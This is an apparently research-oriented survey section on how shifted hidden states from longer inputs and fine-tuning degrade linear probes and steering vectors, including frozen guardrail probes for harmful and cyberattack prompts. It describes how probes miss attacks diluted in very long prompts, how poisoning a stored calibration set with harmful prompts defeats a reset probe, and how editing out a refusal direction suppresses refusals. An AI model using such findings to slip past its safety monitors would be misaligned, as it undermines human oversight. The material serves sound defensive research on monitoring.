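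Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, makes the loss larger. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, rounding barely mattered at 16,384 tokens with an eightfold YaRN setting, raising perplexity from 2.44 to 2.48. At 131,072 tokens with a 32-fold setting, it raised perplexity from 5.39 to 8.70. They attribute this to interpolation producing larger extreme values in the queries and keys, which multiply the rounding errors. Before rotation, any growth in these extremes must come from the hidden states. If this account is right, interpolated models produce hidden states with heavier tails than the original model does on short texts. Qiao and colleagues support their account mainly with error bounds, and their partial fix, rescaling groups of query and key weights, only lowered perplexity from 8.70 to 7.87.

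Accuracy also falls with length even when the model has seen every rotation angle in training. Jet-Long keeps all rotations on the trained grid, yet accuracy with it drops from 74.7 at 256K to 64.0 at 1M for Qwen3-30B, and from 57.6 at 64K to 43.9 at 128K for Llama 3 8B. Some of this decline may occur because longer texts contain more distractors, which makes the tasks harder. Attention dilution, which Jet-Long does not address, is another likely cause. It is therefore unclear how much the hidden states deep in the network still differ from those on short texts after a change of scaling corrects the angles.

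## How shifted activations affect probes and steering vectors

A linear probe scores a hidden state $h$ as $w^\top h + b$, so a shift in $h$ changes the score only through its component along $w$. Even a small shift may therefore change the score a lot, and a large one has no effect if it is orthogonal to $w$.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes to Mistral 7B to detect harmful prompts, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then fine-tuned the model without changing the probes. After 25 steps on general instructions, the average harmless state had moved by 29 standard deviations, almost exactly at right angles to the probe's weight vector $w$ (cosine −0.001), and the false-positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the state had moved by 51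 standard deviations, still nearly at right angles to $w$ (cosine 0.04), but the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target at the worst layer.

### Offset, scale and rotation

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average states of harmful and harmless inputs, and let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of the scores within each class. The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. If the scores follow normal distributions,

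$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_w}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The threshold does not appear in it.

Adding the same offset $c$ to every hidden state adds $w^\top c$ to every score. This moves inputs across the threshold but doesn't change the gap between the classes or the AUROC. Multiplying every state by a positive number $a$ turns a score $s$ into $as + (1-a)b$, which scales the gap and the spread equally, so the AUROC again stays the same. If the difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ turns away from $w$ by an angle $\varphi$, the gap along $w$ shrinks by a factor of $\cos\varphi$, and the AUROC falls.

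For example, put the two classes at +1 and −1 with a spread of 1, and set $b$ and the threshold to zero.

| Change in the states | False positives | Missed positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 92% |
| Offset of 1.5 along $w$ | 69% | 0.6% | 92% |
| All states doubled | 16% | 16% | 92% |
| Class difference turns by 60° | 31% | 31% | 76% |
| Spread doubles in every direction, class averages fixed | 31% | 31% | 76% |

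The last two rows have the same error rates and AUROC, but the causes differ. Fitting a new probe tells them apart, because it recovers the full 92% after a rotation but gains nothing if the classes really overlap more.

Doubling is harmless in the table only because the threshold is zero. A monitor allowed to flag only 1% of harmless inputs needs a threshold of about 1.33 in this example, and doubling every score then raises its false positives from 1% to 4.8%. Probes that read the normalised state avoid this problem because normalisation removes the scale, and they seem to lose little performance. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, fitted probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on normalised states did about as well as probes on raw states, while probes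 that saw only the norm stayed near chance.

An offset that depends on length can lower the AUROC too, if short and long inputs are ranked together. Suppose half the inputs are short with no offset, and half are long with an offset of 1.5. The AUROC is 92% within each half but 87% overall, because many harmless long inputs score higher than harmful short ones. A single threshold cannot suit both halves, so the correction has to depend on length.

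### Recentring

In the offset example, subtracting 1.5 from every score, or moving the threshold to 1.5, restores the original error rates exactly. This correction is called *recentring*, and in practice it requires estimating the offset.

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, worked out when the estimate is good enough to use. In their model, the two classes are equally common and lie at $\pm\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. The method moves the threshold to the average score of $n$ unlabelled inputs. For large $n$, this beats leaving the threshold alone once the true offset exceeds about

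$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With classes at ±1 and 100 inputs, the limit is 0.14, so an offset of 1.5 is well worth correcting.

The method backfires if the mix of classes changes. Suppose the states have not shifted at all, but only 1% of the new inputs are harmful. The average score is then −0.98, and a threshold placed there flags 49% of harmless inputs. The threshold that minimises total errors lies in the other direction, at 2.3, because harmful inputs have become rarer. The average over unlabelled inputs can't be used to tell whether the states shifted or the mix of classes changed.

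In their main experiment, Shire and Kim kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing one public model with another, such as a base model with its instruction-tuned successor. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. An offset of about 1.3 standard deviations would have this effect. They then tried to repair the probes by re-estimating the mean and spread of each channel on traffic with 1% harmful prompts. The probes had been trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the new means were too low. The resulting false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on one dataset and more than 20 times its target on another.

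Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. This method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must be harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

The shift in the average harmless score did not fully explain the change in false positives. In a second set of 63 cases, predictions based on that shift alone were within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 73% of cases. Including the change in the scores' spread raised this to 90.5%. Resetting the threshold handles both changes because it uses the new scores directly.

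These shifts came from new model weights rather than longer inputs, but the algebra is the same. To adapt the repair to longer inputs, a developer could prepend long harmless text to the stored harmless prompts and set a separate threshold for each range of input lengths.

### More tokens without any shift

A probe can also fail on long inputs when every activation is exactly as it was on short ones. Suppose that the probe scores each token separately and flags the input if any token passes the threshold. If each harmless token does so with probability $p$, independently of the others, a harmless input of $n$ tokens is flagged with probability

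$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

For $p = 1/10{,}000$, this is about 10% at 1,000 tokens and 99.995% at 100,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so real rates rise more slowly with length.

Holding the rate at 1% of inputs requires $p$ to be about one in 100,000 at 1,000 tokens and one in 10 million at 100,000 tokens. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold has to rise from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average. The higher threshold misses few additional harmful tokens if they score far above both values. Real scores may have heavier tails, in which case the threshold has to rise further.

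Averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. A 1,000-token request makes up a tenth of a 10,000-token prompt but only about a thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt.

Recentring cannot undo either effect, because the scores of individual tokens have not moved. The remedy is to change how the probe combines them.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues took this approach with their probes that detect cyberattack requests, which they tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. They chose all thresholds without using any long prompts.

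Besides the simple average, the study tested an attention probe, which computes a weighted average and learns how to weight the tokens. Its weights come from a softmax over the whole prompt, so it has the same dilution problem as the model's own attention heads. MultiMax prevents this dilution by replacing the softmax with a maximum. Each head of the probe takes its highest score over all tokens, and the probe adds up the results.

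The design they chose for further experiments lies in between. It computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. They also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

| Probe | Trained on long prompts | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall test error |
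|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | no | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | no | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | no | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Highest ten-token window | no | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | no | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention | yes | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The AlphaEvolve probe has an overall error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the probe trained on long prompts, without the 22-fold increase in training cost. However, the overall error also covers short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The AlphaEvolve probe misses 3.5 times as many long attacks as the probe trained on long prompts.

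The new designs address the number of tokens, and none of them recentres the scores or refits the probe on long inputs to correct for a shift in the activations. Their success is evidence that the activations did not shift much along the probe's directions. If windows were independent, a probe that flags 1.23% of harmless prompts with 900,000 windows each would raise a false alarm in only about one window in 70 million. An upward offset of even one or two standard deviations in the scores would probably have made that rate far higher.

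The averaging probe's results support the same conclusion. It flagged 0.5% of harmless long prompts and 1.05% of harmless short ones, so long prompts did not raise its average score much. A downward shift in scores is harder to rule out and could explain some of the missed attacks. Scoring the same harmful passage in a short and a long prompt would settle this, but the paper reports results only for whole prompts. All the prompts fit within Gemini's supported window, so the results do not apply to direct extrapolation.

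A much smaller test also points to mild effects. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained probes to estimate the range of a model's numerical predictions. Probes trained only on sequences of length 10 to 20 were slightly less well calibrated on shorter and longer sequences than probes trained on lengths 3 to 40, and the error grew with distance from the training range. Because these sequences are so short, the result is only weak evidence about inputs of thousands of tokens.

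### When the old direction stops working

Rotation is the most damaging case, because the information remains in the hidden state but the old probe can no longer read it. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* when they took probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct and applied them to other tasks. They scored how well each probe ranks answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance.

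For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset, but 0.35 when it was trained only on other tasks, such as summarisation. A probe on the last layer fell from 0.54 to −0.14, slightly worse than chance. The measure depends only on the ranking, so moving the threshold would not have improved these scores.

When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on the same dataset, the probes still performed well on each dataset, so the hidden states still contained the information. They conclude that the relationship between hidden states and correctness changes from one task to another. This matches the rotation row in the table above, where training a new probe restores the lost performance.

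This study tests probes on unfamiliar tasks rather than longer inputs, and even the answers it calls "long" average only 38 words. It shows that probes can fail on unfamiliar tasks, but not that long inputs cause such failures. Its results still suggest some precautions, since choices that barely affected performance on familiar data mattered a lot on unfamiliar data. Probes on middle layers transferred better than probes on the last layer, and averaging over the answer's tokens worked better than using only the last one. Stacey and colleagues also tried a method that relies less on the probe and more on the model's own confidence when an input is farther from the training data, measured by Mahalanobis distance. For short answers on unfamiliar tasks, this raised the score from 0.35 to 0.57, the same as using the model's confidence alone.

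### How a steering vector loses strength

Steering has no threshold, so an offset affects it less directly. It also cancels out of a steering vector computed as the difference between two averages, if both contain it. The norm of the states matters more. Suppose that a state has norm $r$ and a cosine of $c$ with a unit concept direction $v$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the cosine to

$$\frac{c+\rho}{\sqrt{1+2c\rho+\rho^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha}{r} .$$

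The result depends on the *relative strength* $\rho$, not on $\alpha$. A vector half as long as the state raises the cosine from 0 to 0.45. If the state's norm doubles and the vector stays the same, the cosine reaches only 0.24. Later layers normalise the state before using it, so the concept is correspondingly weaker in their normalised input.

The first token is an extreme case. In Llama-3.2-3B its norm in the middle layers is about 14 times the typical norm, so the same vector would give it a cosine of only 0.04.

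Keeping the effect constant requires a coefficient that grows in proportion to the norm. To reach a target cosine $\gamma$, it must be

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right).$$

Aparin and Gaintseva tested a method that sets the coefficient for each token in this way, and methods that rotate the state while keeping its norm fixed. At a target cosine of 0.7, letting the norm grow by 20% instead of keeping it fixed gave the lowest perplexity in every test, with little change in the strength of the concept. They suggest that a strongly steered state needs extra length to hold its other information, though they did not test this explanation directly.

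Differences between models and layers also support the idea that a steering vector's effect depends on its size relative to the activations. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model required coefficients of only 5 to 25, far lower than those for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose activations generally have larger norms. In both models, activation norms and the required coefficients increase together from layer to layer.

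A fixed steering vector may weaken at long positions if hidden-state norms keep growing there, which few studies have measured. Long inputs may also weaken steering even if norms stay constant, when a developer steers only the tokens that the model generates and leaves the prompt's states unchanged. With a 100,000-token prompt and 100 generated tokens, a head that attends evenly to all tokens would take 99.9% of its input from unsteered tokens. Heads that focus on recent text would be much less affected.

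A rotation of the concept's direction would probably harm steering as well as probes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering vector. The study compared behaviours, not input lengths, but it suggests that before steering on long inputs, a developer could quickly check whether the vector still separates the two classes on those inputs.

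### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Few, if any, published experiments change only the position at which a steering vector is applied. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a direction that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions, then replayed scripted conversations to the model and tested the direction after each turn.

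The direction kept working on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. After a conversation in which the model's side made mystical claims about chakras, false answers to questions about chakras scored as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The gap between the classes along $w$ had become negative, so refitting the threshold would not help. In another conversation, about whether the model is conscious, the direction reversed and all answers also shifted towards "not factual".

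Lampinen and colleagues then steered the model just before it answered, using a vector that normally makes it more likely to answer yes. With no earlier conversation, this worked on questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same vector made the model more likely to answer no. After the conversation about consciousness, it kept its usual effect. A vector that works late in one conversation therefore may not have the same effect in another.

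Length alone probably doesn't cause the direction to flip. The direction barely changed when the context was a science-fiction story written in response to a request for ten pages, but it flipped back and forth as the speaker changed in a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. These findings suggest that the states may adapt to the role the model is playing. A test of length would have to hold that role fixed while the input grows.

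## Concept directions before and after long-context fine-tuning

Probes and steering vectors fitted to a model may stop working after a developer extends its context. Whether they do depends on how much of the extension comes from rescaling and how much from training.

### What rescaling leaves alone

Slowing the rotary pairs changes only how a head compares queries with keys. Leaving out normalisation, the attention layer updates the state of token $i$ by

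$$h_i \;\leftarrow\; h_i + \sum_{a} W_O^{(a)} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^{(a)}_{ij}\, W_V^{(a)} h_j ,$$

where $a$ runs over the heads and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are each head's value and output matrices. Only the weights $\alpha$ depend on the rotary speeds. The embeddings, the MLPs and all the matrices stay the same, so every component still reads and writes the same directions in the residual stream. If an MLP neuron in layer 10 adds a fixed vector when the text is French, it adds the same vector after rescaling. It may fire more or less strongly, because its input is now a different average of earlier tokens.

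The first token's states do not change, because it attends only to itself, at offset zero, where the rotation has no effect at any speed. Dynamic NTK changes the rotations only once the text passes the trained length, so every state in a shorter text also stays the same. YaRN with a fixed factor changes the attention weights even in a 50-token prompt, so a direction fitted before the change may shift a little.

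Fine-tuning can change any of the matrices, so the guarantee no longer holds. But rotating the whole residual stream would not lower the next-token loss, since every matrix that reads or writes the stream would have to change to match and the predictions would stay the same. Concept directions should therefore move mainly where the model learns something new.

### A model extended from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens

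Huber and colleagues compared a model's internals before and after extending its context window. The model has 1.1 billion parameters and was distilled from Llama 4 Scout, meaning it was trained to match the larger model's output probabilities. The first training phase used 100 billion tokens in windows of 2,048. The second used 10 billion more in windows of 128,000, filled with the same kind of short documents. They tried three settings for the rotary base, and the one that did best on retrieval tests used 10,000 in the first phase and 500,000 in the second.

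To find out what the second phase had changed, they gave both checkpoints the same input of 64 identical blocks that they gave Scout. At layers 0 and 30, they measured the distance between the two checkpoints' query vectors for the same token in each block. The change was concentrated in certain spans of channels, mainly those that rotate slowly, and the spans in between hardly changed. The distance did not grow with position.

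A query matrix reads from the residual stream but never writes to it. If fine-tuning changed only the queries, it would alter which tokens a head attends to but not the vectors the head can add, which would help preserve concept directions. But Huber and colleagues measured only queries, so the rest of the network may have changed too.

The concentration in slow channels has other possible explanations. The distances are absolute, so channels with large values will show large changes even if every channel changes by the same percentage. Some of the change may also come from further training of any kind, and there is no control model trained on 10 billion more tokens at the old length and base to show how much.

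The flat profile across positions is partly a result of the experiment's design. Before rotation, a query at layer 0 depends only on the token, which is the same in all 64 copies. The layer 0 queries of any two checkpoints would therefore differ by the same amount at every position, and only the deeper layer could have shown a difference that grew with position.

### Whether position alone changes a state

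Huber and colleagues also reported that the hidden states of identical blocks drift apart with position in Llama 4 Scout. They suggest that this drift lets the larger model pass positional information to the smaller one, even between documents that cannot attend to each other. If so, a probe would need to correct for a token's index even in a short, standalone document.

The claim depends on the attention mask. Tokens have the same relative positions within every copy, so with relative encoding and exact arithmetic, the copies can differ only if tokens can attend to earlier copies.

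Huber and colleagues write that the segments do not attend to one another, and the mask they used in training enforces this. They do not state which mask they used for the run on Scout, but the comparison of the two small checkpoints, which used the same repeated input, offers a clue. The earlier checkpoint had been trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. With an ordinary causal mask, the text would have reached 64 times that length by the last copy, which should have badly disrupted the checkpoint's deep layers. The flat profile suggests that the mask did separate the copies in that comparison.

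Scout's outputs also suggest this. Its ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same across copies, whereas a model that could attend to earlier text would probably have used the first copy to predict the later ones.

If the mask also separated the copies in Scout, something other than the rotation of relative offsets must cause the drift. Possible causes include rounding and Scout's rescaling of attention scores, if that rescaling depends on a token's index. Running the test with both masks and 32-bit numbers would settle the question.

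Distillation beat ordinary training at every setting of the rotary base, but that could be because it gives a more informative training signal, even if it transfers no positional information. Huber and colleagues call their evidence correlational and propose a test with a short-context teacher. Until someone runs that test, the safer assumption for probes is that a token's index matters little by itself and the tokens it can attend to matter much more.

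### Attention heads that keep their role

Other evidence comes from *retrieval heads*, which copy facts from earlier text. When the model repeats a planted sentence, a retrieval head puts its largest attention weight on the token the model is about to write. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored every head by the share of the sentence it copies this way. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. They also compared base models with versions extended to longer contexts by further pretraining, including an 80K version of Llama 2 7B and a 200K version of Yi-6B. The correlation between scores in a base model and its variants was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated model families.

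In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked retrieval heads while extending the context length of Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B from 32K to 64K. They trained it on 200 billion tokens and raised the rotary base from 500,000 to 2 million. After the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the 30 strongest retrieval heads were still in the top 30. Each later checkpoint shared 28 or 29 of its top 30 with the previous one. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 30 would share about one. At least 17 of the original 30 were still in the top 30 at the end, even if every head that later dropped out was one of them.

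Retrieval scores rose during this training, so it mostly strengthened heads that already performed retrieval. The larger turnover among retrieval heads at the start may reflect the sudden change of rotary base. Concept directions might also move most in that period, but nobody has measured this.

If the same heads do retrieval before and after fine-tuning, that is only indirect evidence that concept directions are preserved, because a head can keep copying the right tokens while the vectors it writes slowly change. But retrieval heads work only if the states they read still carry token identity in a form their matrices can use, so a drastic change to the residual stream is unlikely.

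In another test, Liang and colleagues added more text before a planted sentence while keeping the distance between that sentence and the question fixed. Before the long-context training, the perplexity of the correct answer rose as the preceding text grew. Afterwards it stayed low and changed much less. If the hidden states also became less sensitive to the amount of preceding text, a probe fitted on short prompts would transfer better to long ones in the tuned model than in the original.

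### Directions after other kinds of fine-tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment close to the one needed here, but on post-training instead of long-context fine-tuning. It compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and with Meta's instruction-tuned release. For each model, it computed a truthfulness direction from the average hidden states of true and false statements.

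The truthfulness directions had high cosine similarity across the three models. A probe fitted to the base model classified the instruction-tuned model's states about as well as one fitted to that model itself, from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better across six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned models also flipped their true/false answers about as effectively as adding their own.

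The results for refusal were different. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model refused harmful prompts after the researchers removed a refusal direction from its states, and how often it refused harmless prompts after they added one.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
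| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. Models learn to refuse during post-training but learn to represent which statements are true during pretraining, so it makes sense that the refusal direction changed and the truthfulness direction did not. Shire and Kim's frozen harmfulness probes fit this pattern, since a little fine-tuning on safety data damaged them far more than the same amount on general instructions. Long-context training mostly teaches a model to retrieve and combine distant information. By the same reasoning, it should leave truthfulness and language directions unchanged and may change directions related to retrieval.

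Researchers can test thousands of directions at once with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He et al. ran the residual-stream SAEs they had trained on base Llama-3.1-8B on the instruction-tuned version, using real user chats. To measure quality, they replaced the model's states at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the prediction loss rose. They found no significant deterioration in any layer but the last. At layer 15, the loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the tuned one.

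He and colleagues caution that the smaller rise may only mean that predicting chat text is more robust to errors. The test also measures the dictionary as a whole, so a few safety-relevant features could have changed meaning without much effect on the loss. The failure in the last layer is a reason to build probes on middle layers if a model is likely to be trained further.

### Steering built into the weights

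A developer can also build a steering edit into the weights. Removing a direction $d$ of length 1 from everything a matrix $W$ writes to the residual stream gives

$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W .$$

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the refusal direction in five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a partial version of the edit in two of them. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models in the ordinary way. After supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset, the refusal rate rose to 61%, which undid 69% of the effect. After reinforcement learning from human feedback on another dataset, it was 7%. A similar edit that made answers shorter lost about a quarter of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and none after reinforcement learning.

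About 0.1% of the examples in the supervised dataset were refusals, which was enough to bring refusal back in the edited models. The same training barely changed the refusal rate of unedited models. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, so Glass and colleagues conclude that the models regained refusal in some way other than undoing the edit. They suspect that the original direction no longer controls refusal in these models, but they did not steer along it again to check.

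A developer who edits a model to suppress a behaviour and then extends its context faces the same risk if the long training documents contain examples of that behaviour. The result also shows that inspecting the weights is not enough, because a direction can look intact after tuning but no longer affect the model's behaviour.

### Scores on short tasks after long-context tuning

Behaviour on short inputs is a weaker check. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 7B with versions fine-tuned for 32K and 80K tokens and found generally similar performance on short tasks, with slight gains in places. Damage to the features these tasks rely on should have lowered the scores.

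More recent work mostly lacks the original model as a baseline. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-4B on 2,048 long-context examples from each of nine training sets and tested them on nine short benchmarks. Depending on the training set, average scores ranged from 56.1 to 64.5 for Llama and from 60.2 to 68.8 for Qwen. The choice of data matters a lot for short-context ability, but without scores for the untuned models, the results do not show whether tuning helped or hurt. Both models already had context windows of at least 128K, so this was instruction tuning on long documents, not context extension.

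*Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) helps explain why short-context ability might survive long-context fine-tuning. When 16K training windows were packed with documents that could not attend to one another, tokens with less than 4K of usable context accounted for 72.6% of the loss. Most of the training signal therefore still rewards good predictions from short contexts, which should keep the representations used there roughly in place. Giving more weight to tokens with long contexts raised the average score on six short benchmarks by only 0.24 points, but the baseline was standard long-context training, not the untuned model.

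During fine-tuning, a model's later layers adapt along with its hidden states, but a frozen probe does not, so the probe can fail even when the model keeps its scores.

### The missing before-and-after experiment

There seems to be no published study that extracts the same concept direction from a model before and after context extension. The experiment would be cheap, since Llama 2 7B and Yi-6B both exist in short- and long-context versions. For Llama 2 7B, which has a trained length of 4,096 tokens, it would compare

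- the original model,
- the original weights with the extended model's rotary settings, and
- the extended model.

The second of these separates the effect of rescaling from that of training. A developer could add a fourth model, trained on the same number of extra tokens at the old length, to measure how far directions drift from further training alone.

Each model would read the same labelled statements after unrelated text of, say, 500, 3,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The original model is a usable reference only at the first two lengths, because it breaks down past 4,096 tokens. The direction in each model is again the difference between the two average states.

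A simple cosine between the directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two models would mislead, because each estimate contains noise. Suppose that the states have 4,096 channels with a standard deviation of 1 and that the two classes lie 5 apart. With 200 statements per class, two independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only about 0.38, and with 5,000 per class about 0.94. Using the same statements in both models creates the opposite problem, because the noise is then partly shared and can make different directions look alike. Splitting the statements into halves 1 and 2 corrects for both:

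$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos(w_A^{1},\, w_B^{2})}{\sqrt{\cos(w_A^{1},\, w_A^{2})\,\cos(w_B^{1},\, w_B^{2})}} .$$

The denominator measures how well each model's direction agrees with itself. If the direction has not changed, the result is close to 1 whatever the number of statements.

Probe transfer would then show whether a change in the direction matters in practice. Each row of the table uses a probe and threshold fitted on one set of states and applied unchanged to another.

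| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original, short | Original weights with new rotary settings, short | Rescaling |
| Original, short | Extended model, short | Rescaling and training |
| Original, short | Extended model, long | Rescaling, training and length |
| Extended model, short | Extended model, long | Length within the new window |
| Extended model, long | Extended model, long (new statements) | Best achievable result |

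For each row, the test should report both ranking accuracy and the false-positive rate at the fixed threshold.

The steering test would compare the effects of adding the original model's direction, the extended model's own direction, and a random control direction to the extended model at the same token positions. All three need the same length relative to the hidden state's norm, which may have changed. The test should measure the change in an answer's probability rather than count flipped answers. In the Hunyuan training, accuracy at finding a planted fact reached 100% by 50 billion tokens, but the perplexity of the correct answer kept improving until 150 billion, so a yes/no measure would have missed most of that improvement.

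The concepts should include some that long-context training would not be expected to alter, such as language or truthfulness, and at least one that it targets, such as whether the text contains the answer to a question. If the cosine between the old and new directions is high but false alarms increase, the probe would need a new threshold. If the cosine is low but a refitted probe works, a new direction would be needed. If the cosine is high and the probe works but steering no longer has an effect, the model probably produces the behaviour through a different mechanism, as Glass and colleagues suspect of their edited models.
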